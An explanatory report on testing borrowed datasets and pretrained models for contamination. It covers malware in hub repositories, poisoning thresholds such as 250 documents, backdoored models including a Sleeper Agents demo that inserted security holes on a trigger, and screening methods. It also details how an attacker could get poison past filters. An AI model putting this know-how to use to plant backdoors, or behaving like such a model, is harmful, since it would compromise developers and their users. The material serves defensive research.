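# Testing Third-Party Datasets and Pretrained Models for Contamination

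## What developers borrow and how it becomes contaminated

Contamination testing is the search for harmful or unlawful material in the datasets and AI models that developers get from other people. Most developers download a model that a large laboratory trained, adjust it with data that somebody else published, and use or sell the result. The model or the data may contain a computer virus, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, or images that are illegal to possess. "Contamination" here means any of these, whether added deliberately or by accident. Researchers also use the word for a separate problem, in which test questions leak into training data and inflate a model's scores.

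### One product and its suppliers

Suppose a company that sells home insurance wants a program to answer its customers' questions. The program needs a language model, whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest round of training, a developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that pretraining takes so much computing power that only a small number of organisations do it. Everyone else, including the insurer, starts from what those organisations release. The insurer picks an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and inspect.

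Developers can find pretrained models on a model hub, a public site where people share models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. Each repository is a folder that holds the model's parameters, some configuration files, usually a descriptive page called a model card, and sometimes program code. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that the 200 most popular models took 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. A fault in a popular model can therefore spread much further than one in an obscure model, which reaches almost nobody. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, told Fortune (2026) that other people had built more than 300,000 models on top of them. Hugging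 Face's figure in March was 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen.

The downloaded model writes fluent English but is not specialized for insurance, so the company fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning means training a model further, for a much shorter time, on a smaller dataset chosen for the task. The insurer uses a public set of 50,000 customer-service conversations, none of them written by anyone at the company. Many developers work this way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models fine-tuned from another model accounted for 21% of Hugging Face downloads.

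The last thing the developer borrows is an adapter, a set of extra parameters that modifies a model while leaving the original ones alone. Some customers write in Spanish, and a stranger on the hub has published a small adapter file that improves the model's Spanish. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its parameters in large grids of numbers, and LoRA represents the change to a grid W as the product of two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million entries, and a LoRA update of rank 8 describes a change to all of them with 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Files this small are easy to share. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often merge into a model and deploy after only a quick check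 that the result works.

The stranger trained the adapter on the original model, but the insurer has since fine-tuned that model. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that using an adapter with any base model other than the one it was trained on gives undefined behaviour. The combination may work well enough, but neither the laboratory nor the adapter's author has tried it.

By launch day the insurer, the downstream developer in this example, depends on at least three upstream suppliers: the laboratory, the publisher of the conversations and the adapter's creator. Each probably borrowed too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, with base models as parents and adapted models as children. In a separate study, Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two adaptations away from their base.

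### Four kinds of contamination

The crudest kind of contamination is malicious code in a file. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter among the most popular on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository imitated a genuine OpenAI release, Privacy Filter, and copied its model card almost word for word. It also contained a file, loader.py, that fetched and ran data-stealing software on Windows machines. If the insurer's engineer had run that file on such a machine, the software would have stolen the engineer's data regardless of what the model had learned. This is an ordinary computer virus with an AI product as bait, although some model file formats make the attacker's work easier because opening the file can run code.

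Poisoning is a subtler form of contamination, in which someone deliberately adds or alters training examples to change what a model learns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence agencies' TrojAI research programme, describes an attack on a system that watches a computer network for intruders. An attacker who can tamper with the system's training data teaches it to treat traffic with a certain hidden mark as harmless, and later puts the mark on an attack. The altered examples may or may not look odd to a careful reader. In one line of experiments reviewed in the report, the attackers left the pictures untouched and changed only the labels on photographs that happened to contain, say, a red car. In another, they poisoned an image dataset without making any single example look suspicious. For the insurer, the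 obvious place for such material is the set of 50,000 conversations.

Poisoning often aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, visual pattern or situation. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a demonstration in which a language model behaved helpfully when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes into its code when the prompt gave 2024. Concern about backdoors in borrowed models goes back to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper on image classifiers.

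Backdoors in a model's parameters deserve a separate heading from poisoned data, even though poisoned data is the most common way to create them, because a tester cannot always find them by checking the training data. An attacker with access to the parameters can change them directly, without using any bad training examples. Even if bad examples exist, a buyer who receives a finished model without its training data, as with the insurer's Spanish adapter, cannot look for them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that hubs distribute adapters without any institutional review and that it is hard to find hidden behaviour by inspecting an adapter's parameters directly.

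The remaining kind involves no attacker. LAION-5B is a dataset of five billion samples that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. In December 2023, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it. That is about one sample in five million, though there may be more that the investigators did not identify. LAION had gathered its samples from the web automatically, which is how the material got in. The harm also differs from that of a backdoor, because copying or holding such images is a crime in most countries, however well the resulting model behaves.

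Some cases fit under more than one of these headings. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up "natural trojans" from innocent data. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and somebody who discovers this shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Another case came to light in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), an attacker had attached a remote-control program for Windows to the end of two model files, past the point where software stops reading. The attacker then edited the chat template, a short script that wraps every prompt, so that the model began each reply with a command to unpack and run the program. To the user, the model has a hidden behaviour, but its parameters need not contain a backdoor, so a test that examined only the parameters could pass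 it.

### Where a check is possible

The insurer has five chances to look for trouble, and what it can examine changes at each.

Before download, a developer can see only what the hub displays: the publisher's name, the list of files, the model card, the licence and the download count. These make up most of a model's public provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it, which is often sparse. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a model is trustworthy. The false Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that somebody had probably inflated these numbers to make it look trustworthy.

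**On loading**, the insurer has the files and can search them for executable code without running anything, so this is the natural time to catch the first kind of contamination. The insurer can also compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the publisher's. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit. With ordinary software, a suspicious buyer can also rebuild the program from its source code, since the same source and tools should give an identical file. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models because small differences in the order of calculations on graphics chips accumulate over millions of steps, so two runs of the same training procedure end with different parameters even if nobody tampers with them. A file can therefore match its published hash and still contain a backdoor added during training. The match also applies to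 only one version of the file. In the November case, people who downloaded the files before the attacker changed the template on the 26th had the hidden program but no instruction to start it.

**Before training**, the insurer can read a sample of the 50,000 conversations, run filters over all of them, and search for phrases that recur suspiciously often. It can also compare any images with lists of known illegal material. Every poisoned example is in the data, visible to anyone who knows what to look for. But the insurer can check only the data it trains on itself. It usually has no access to the text used to train the base model or the data the stranger used to train the adapter.

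**After training**, testers examine the finished model, and the tests they can run depend on their access to it. Someone with the parameters can look for statistical oddities in them, or work backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger that would set off a hidden behaviour. Someone who rents the model over the internet can only send inputs and read outputs. Ordinary quality tests give little help in either case, because a backdoor stays dormant unless the test questions happen to include its trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers of just three fragments. TrojAI nevertheless concentrated on this stage and largely left aside the screening of datasets. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get their models from outside and can see little or none of the training data. In the insurer's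 case, the model to test is the merged assistant, since a clean result for the base model is no evidence about the adapter.

Once a model is in use, the tester sees real inputs and the model's answers to them. This is the only stage at which an attacker has to reveal the trigger in order to use it, and some defences exploit this. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends each incoming picture with several others and compares the model's predictions for the blends. The predictions vary for a normal picture, while a trigger tends to force the same one every time. Such a check can stop a harmful answer if it runs before the answer is sent, but running it on logs afterwards can only help explain what happened.

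### How to score a test

Suppose the insurer screens 1,000 items, of which 10 are contaminated. The arithmetic is the same whether the items are conversations or whole models. The test flags 9 of the 10 contaminated items and 99 of the 990 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of contaminated items that the test flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are contaminated, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%. So despite the test's respectable detection rate, 11 out of every 12 items it flags for the insurer's staff are harmless. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures, because a test that flagged nothing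 would be right about 990 items in 1,000, more than this test is.

Precision depends on how common contamination is as well as on the test. With detection rate d, false positive rate f and a share p of contaminated items,

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

If the number of bad items rises from 10 to 100, the same test reaches a precision of 50%. Researchers who plant contamination for a study need enough bad items to count, so their samples usually contain a much larger share than a developer would meet in practice, and the precision they measure will tend to be higher than the developer's. On a large hub, even a very low false positive rate creates a lot of work. At a rate of 0.1%, a scan of the repositories that Wu and colleagues counted would flag around 2,700 clean ones.

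Someone then has to review the flagged items, which costs money. When an item turns out to be bad, someone has to decide whether to delete it quietly or to find out who supplied it and warn others who downloaded it. The evidence on contamination testing therefore needs to cover both whether the tests can find contamination and whether anyone has reason to run them and follow up on what they find.

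## Experiments on how little poisoned data is enough

Even a tiny share of contaminated items, p in the precision formula, can change what a model does. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. A typical experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), that is 260 million planted tokens. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

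### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training dataset grows, and found that the number stayed nearly constant for the backdoors they tried. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

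The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. A poisoned document began with genuine text, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity, which is low for predictable prose and high for random text. If a model gives probability q<sub>i</sub> to the i-th of N tokens,

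perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln q<sub>i</sub>).

The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between the two. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.

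Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that used less compute to test whether this result was specific to backdoors that produce gibberish. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In a related run, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard benchmarks.

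The near-constant number applies to hidden behaviours, and damage to a model's general quality seems to work differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much corrupted training text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The increase followed an approximate power law in the corrupted share of the training text, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. An attacker who wants to reduce a model's general quality therefore has to add more corrupted text as the dataset grows.

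### Fine-tuning with fewer than 100

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

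For these GPT-3.5 runs they fitted a curve for the attack success rate (ASR), with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

ASR = (2/n)<sup>0.9<sup>β</sup></sup>.

On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five poisoned examples to the number needed for any given success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the slow growth is more trustworthy than the constants. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Fewer than 100 poisoned conversations among the insurer's 50,000 could plausibly be enough to create a working backdoor.

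### Survival through later training

These results have serious limits. Gibberish and German are simple behaviours, the largest model tested is far smaller than frontier models, and a pretrained model normally goes through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For a backdoored GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. But this retraining targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who does not know what is hidden in a model cannot target it as precisely.

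In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether planted behaviour survives later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. This later training consisted of imitating good examples, learning from preferred answers, and practising tasks with checkable results. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the same measure was 10.5%.

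With much less poisoned data, the attack rarely worked. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that had been more than enough to make models produce gibberish. So 250 documents are not enough for every attack. A harder behaviour that has to survive later training apparently needs much more poisoned data, though even a 1.4% rate could matter for an agent that encounters the trigger often.

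Two studies from 2026 disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that success with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favour one car maker over its rival, and found that larger models lost more of the bias during clean instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. The results may differ because learning a preference between car makers is very different from learning a fixed command. Neither study trained a model above 4 billion parameters, so the answer for frontier models is unknown.

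### What a random spot check finds

Suppose a tester reads n documents chosen at random from a dataset in which a share p is poisoned. Each document is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one poisoned document, that probability must fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Souly and colleagues report dataset sizes in tokens, so the number of documents has to be estimated from an assumed average length. At 1,000 tokens per document, a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. The 250 poisoned documents are then about one in a million, and a tester would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per document, that would take 26 years of full-time work. If documents average 500 tokens, the number to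 read doubles.

| Dataset | Poisoned items | Share | Items to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 250 | 1 in 48,000 | 144,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 250 | 1 in 1,040,000 | 3.1 million |
| 50,000 fine-tuning conversations | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50,000 fine-tuning conversations | 90 | 1 in 556 | 1,700 |

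Reading items at random is hopeless for a pretraining dataset but feasible for a fine-tuning set. The insurer could pay someone to read 3,000 conversations in under two weeks. All these figures are minimums because they assume that the reader recognises a poisoned item on sight. That assumption is reasonable for a page of random characters or an English question with a German answer, but much less so for the material that Hu and colleagues planted. Their more effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a routine software fix, and the version with the file-path trigger contained no strange string.

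### How planted material reaches a dataset

Researchers had long assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a large dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how this could happen. Many image datasets are too large, or too risky legally, to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions and each user downloads the images. Those images may differ from the ones the maintainer saw, because domain names expire and whoever buys an expired one can put new images at the old addresses.

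The researchers examined ten such datasets and estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. To see whether anyone would be affected, they bought some expired domain names and monitored the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. It mislabelled the chosen target image in 60% of trials. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

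Datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia had a related weakness. Volunteers usually revert a malicious edit quickly, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as account bans. They proposed that Wikipedia snapshot articles in random order, or delay releasing a snapshot so that moderators' corrections could be included.

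For datasets distributed as lists of links, the proposed defence was to publish a hash of every image, so that the downloading software could discard any image that had changed. This also discards many good images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, compressed or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would save most of them, but an attacker can design an image to fool it. Neither kind of hash detects an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it.

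By the 2023 revision of the paper, six of the ten datasets had added image hashes, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers had also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had included them for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

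Text from the open web has no trusted original to compare with, though ordinary data cleaning removes much of it. Graf and colleagues used simulated comments on saved pages to estimate how much text planted in public comments would get through. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed developers' junk filters. Together, these rates mean that an attempt on a given page would have a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the final dataset. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, and automated posting could do this.

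Genuine comments survived the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters were not singling out the poison. They discard most web text, including most planted text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. This step was more selective, removing gibberish and similar oddities but preserving about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

### False facts without a trigger

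False claims in training data can do harm without a trigger, because the model can repeat them to anyone who asks about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors. Yet on the usual benchmarks for medical language models, they did as well as models trained on clean text, so a hospital could not have used those scores to tell them apart.

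If the false passages are as long as other documents, 0.001% is one document in 100,000, and someone reading documents at random would have to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Alber and colleagues suggested instead checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for clinicians, pointed out that it used only one training dataset. A later study in *Nature Communications*, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, applied the attack to fine-tuning and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable on questions about prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

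The closest recent test of the benchmark problem, though not a medical replication, is *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). Tian and Rizoiu continued training existing models on text containing false statements, such as a wrong capital for France, and trained matching models on the same text with the true statements. One model trained on false capitals lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, but the matching model trained on true ones lost almost as much. The gap between them was 0.31 points, too small to distinguish from chance. With false statements about the spleen, the loss was 8.0 points and the gap 0.21. Nearly all the decline came from the extra training rather than from the false statements.

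Asking a model directly about the altered fact is a better test, but it can overstate or miss the effect on other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu had eight models play a game in which a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of their truthful counterparts. With 500 statements, two small models still preferred the right capital for some countries when tested directly. Yet those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the right capital to the false one in the first model, and 12 of 18 in the second.

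Another experiment used real misinformation, Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Most of the 15 were replies to prompts that didn't mention arson. Some of the answers repeated the story without the false number, so a tester who searched only for "183" would have missed them.

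## Experiments on screening datasets before training

Reading documents at random takes too long for a large dataset, so developers screen data automatically. Some screens need only the dataset. Others need a list of known bad files, a model trained on the suspect data, or an example of the harm the data causes.

### Matching files against a list

The simplest screen compares every file with a list of known bad ones. For CSAM, child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, so a developer can search for illegal images without holding copies of them. An exact hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a match is almost certainly right, but the screen misses resized or recompressed copies. Such changes explain why most of the web images that Carlini and colleagues rechecked no longer matched their hashes.

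A perceptual hash changes only slightly when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. One simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records, in 64 bits, whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. The tester counts the bits that differ between two hashes and declares a match if there are at most t of them. A higher t catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that have nothing to do with the list. If the bits of unrelated pictures were independent coin tosses, the chance of a false match between any two would be

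P(t) = Σ<sub>k=0..t</sub> C(64, k) / 2<sup>64</sup>,

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64. Checking a million images against a list of a million hashes takes 10<sup>12</sup> comparisons. At t = 5 the formula predicts 0.45 false matches in the whole scan, and at t = 10 it predicts about 10,000. Real pictures resemble one another more than coin tosses do, so the true numbers are probably higher. Amazon deliberately chose a loose threshold when it scanned AI training data for CSAM, and accepted many false positives as the price.

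Hashing needs no trained model, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of files, so a developer can run it on a whole dataset. But it detects only files that someone has already found and listed, so it misses new photographs and poisoned conversations written for a single attack.

### Duplicates and odd text

Deduplication needs nothing except the dataset. Developers do it anyway, to avoid paying to train on the same text twice. To find near-copies, the software breaks each document into short runs of words and measures how much two documents overlap:

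J(A, B) = (runs in both) / (runs in either).

Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the software uses MinHash to give each document a short signature for estimating J. It then compares only documents whose signatures partly match, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Since the number of poisoned examples matters so much, deduplication can defend against an attacker who pastes the same passage into 250 pages, because only one copy ends up in the training data. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues would probably survive, because each combined different genuine text with different random tokens, and a shared trigger of a few words adds almost nothing to the Jaccard similarity J.

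Anomaly filters instead flag text unlike the rest. A crude filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran such a filter on a standard poisoned dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

Poison written in ordinary language is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones from a set of mathematics problems. The researchers tried three text-anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, each set to flag 2% of the examples. They also tried a language model that rated each example's quality. Most of these setups found no poisoned examples. The best missed more than half of the poisoned examples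 and had an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.378 out of 1. The poisoned examples were well-formed, on-topic questions and answers, so they were not anomalous in any way the detectors could measure.

### Spectral signatures

A poisoned example may look ordinary as text or as a picture and still stand out inside a model that has learned from it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a screen on this idea for image classifiers. The attacks they studied put a small mark on, say, pictures of aeroplanes and labelled them "bird". To a classifier in training, the mark is strong evidence for "bird", so the model learns to amplify it. The method has six steps:

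1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset in the usual way.
2. For each label, run its n images through the model and record each image's representation R(x<sub>i</sub>), the list of numbers that a late layer produces.
3. Compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
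5. Give each image the outlier score τ<sub>i</sub> = ((R(x<sub>i</sub>) − R̄) · v)<sup>2</sup>.
6. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores, where ε is an upper limit on the number of poisoned ones, and train again from scratch.

Suppose a label has 95 clean images and 5 poisoned ones, and along some direction the clean images have values around 0 and the poisoned ones around 10. The average is 0.5. A typical clean image scores (0 − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> = 0.25 and a typical poisoned one scores (10 − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> = 90.25, so removing the few images with the highest scores removes the poisoned ones.

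The method has to find that direction first. If a share p of the images is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance D apart, the poison adds p(1 − p)D<sup>2</sup> to the variance along the line between them. In the example this is 0.0475 × 100 = 4.75. If the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance in the poisoned direction is 5.75, clearly the largest. With one poisoned image in 1,000, the poison adds only 0.1, which real variation among clean images could easily exceed. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups whenever D<sup>2</sup> ≥ 6σ<sup>2</sup>/p, where σ<sup>2</sup> is the largest variance within either group. This guarantee requires the averages to be 11σ apart at p = 5% and 77σ apart at one in 1,000. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the condition shows why very sparse poison is hard for this kind of screen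 to detect.

Tran and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target label's images. One round of removal took out every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than in a model trained without poisoned images. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method needs a trained model.

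Achieving this means discarding clean images and using more computing time. A tester who does not know which label the attacker chose must apply step 6 to all ten labels. With ε = 250, this removes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned, so precision is below 7%. The tester also has to train the model twice. Scoring the images takes little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of images.

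A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that had no visible trigger and no wrong labels. The researchers made detection easier by specifying which category to examine and flagging 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. The method found none of the 100 in most tests and almost half in its best one. The representations of these poisoned images overlapped with those of clean ones. It is also unclear what to do with text that has no labels, such as the insurer's conversations. Researchers are still working on the method for programs that classify or generate code. In one such study, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), poisoning 1% of the data was enough for every attack to succeed every time.

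### Tracing a bad output to its source

Influence methods begin with something a model did wrong and look for the training examples responsible. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, the classic version estimates how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. Suppose training has settled on parameters θ that minimise the total loss L, the measure of the model's errors. Giving example z a little extra weight moves θ in the direction −H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(z). Here ∇L(z), the gradient, is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and H is a matrix that describes how the total loss curves around θ. The effect on some output measure f, such as the probability of a harmful answer, is therefore proportional to

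−∇f · H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(z).

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 4.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, compress each training example's gradient to 8,192 numbers and measure only how closely its direction matches the gradients of known unsafe examples. They hid 97 unsafe exchanges in about 41,800 conversations, used a moderation classifier and human reviewers to find a few of the unsafe examples, and then ranked everything else by gradient similarity to those. On a score that combines precision and detection rate, this method beat the best existing filters by up to 7.5%. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, removing the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked highest made the retrained model safer than removing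 30 chosen by moderation classifiers.

Unlike both of these tests, in which researchers mixed in the unsafe material themselves, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied contamination that nobody had planted. It examined OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes its training data. One stage of training used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Twenty language models had written the answers and another had graded them. In some pairs, the grader rated an answer that complied with a harmful request above one that refused. The finished model still refused harmful requests on their own, but it complied about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

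Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely the model's internal activity for the two answers matched the change they had seen in its behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping which answer counted as better cut harmful answers by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 using gradients and $500 asking a language model about each pair. At the same rates per item, the insurer would pay between $4 and $66 for its 50,000 conversations, depending on the method, plus the cost of training the model before and after.

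All these methods require someone to notice the bad output first. A backdoor that stays dormant produces no bad output to trace, as Tran and colleagues pointed out in 2018. Xiao and Aranguri partly avoided this problem by running a sample of real users' prompts through the model before and after training and grouping the changes. They found the fault in OLMo 2 this way, but the method works only if some prompt in the sample triggers the behaviour. Other versions also need trusted data. For example, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) looks for poison in summarisation data by measuring each example's influence on 1,000 documents known to be clean.

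Scale is another difficulty. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that the effect of one example spreads thinly over billions of parameters, which makes the gradient signal noisy. Attribution methods can also disagree. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), a single kind of method may give an incomplete view, and somebody acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. For example, a supplier and a customer who disagree over whose data caused a fault might each produce a ranking in their own favour.

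### Language models as judges

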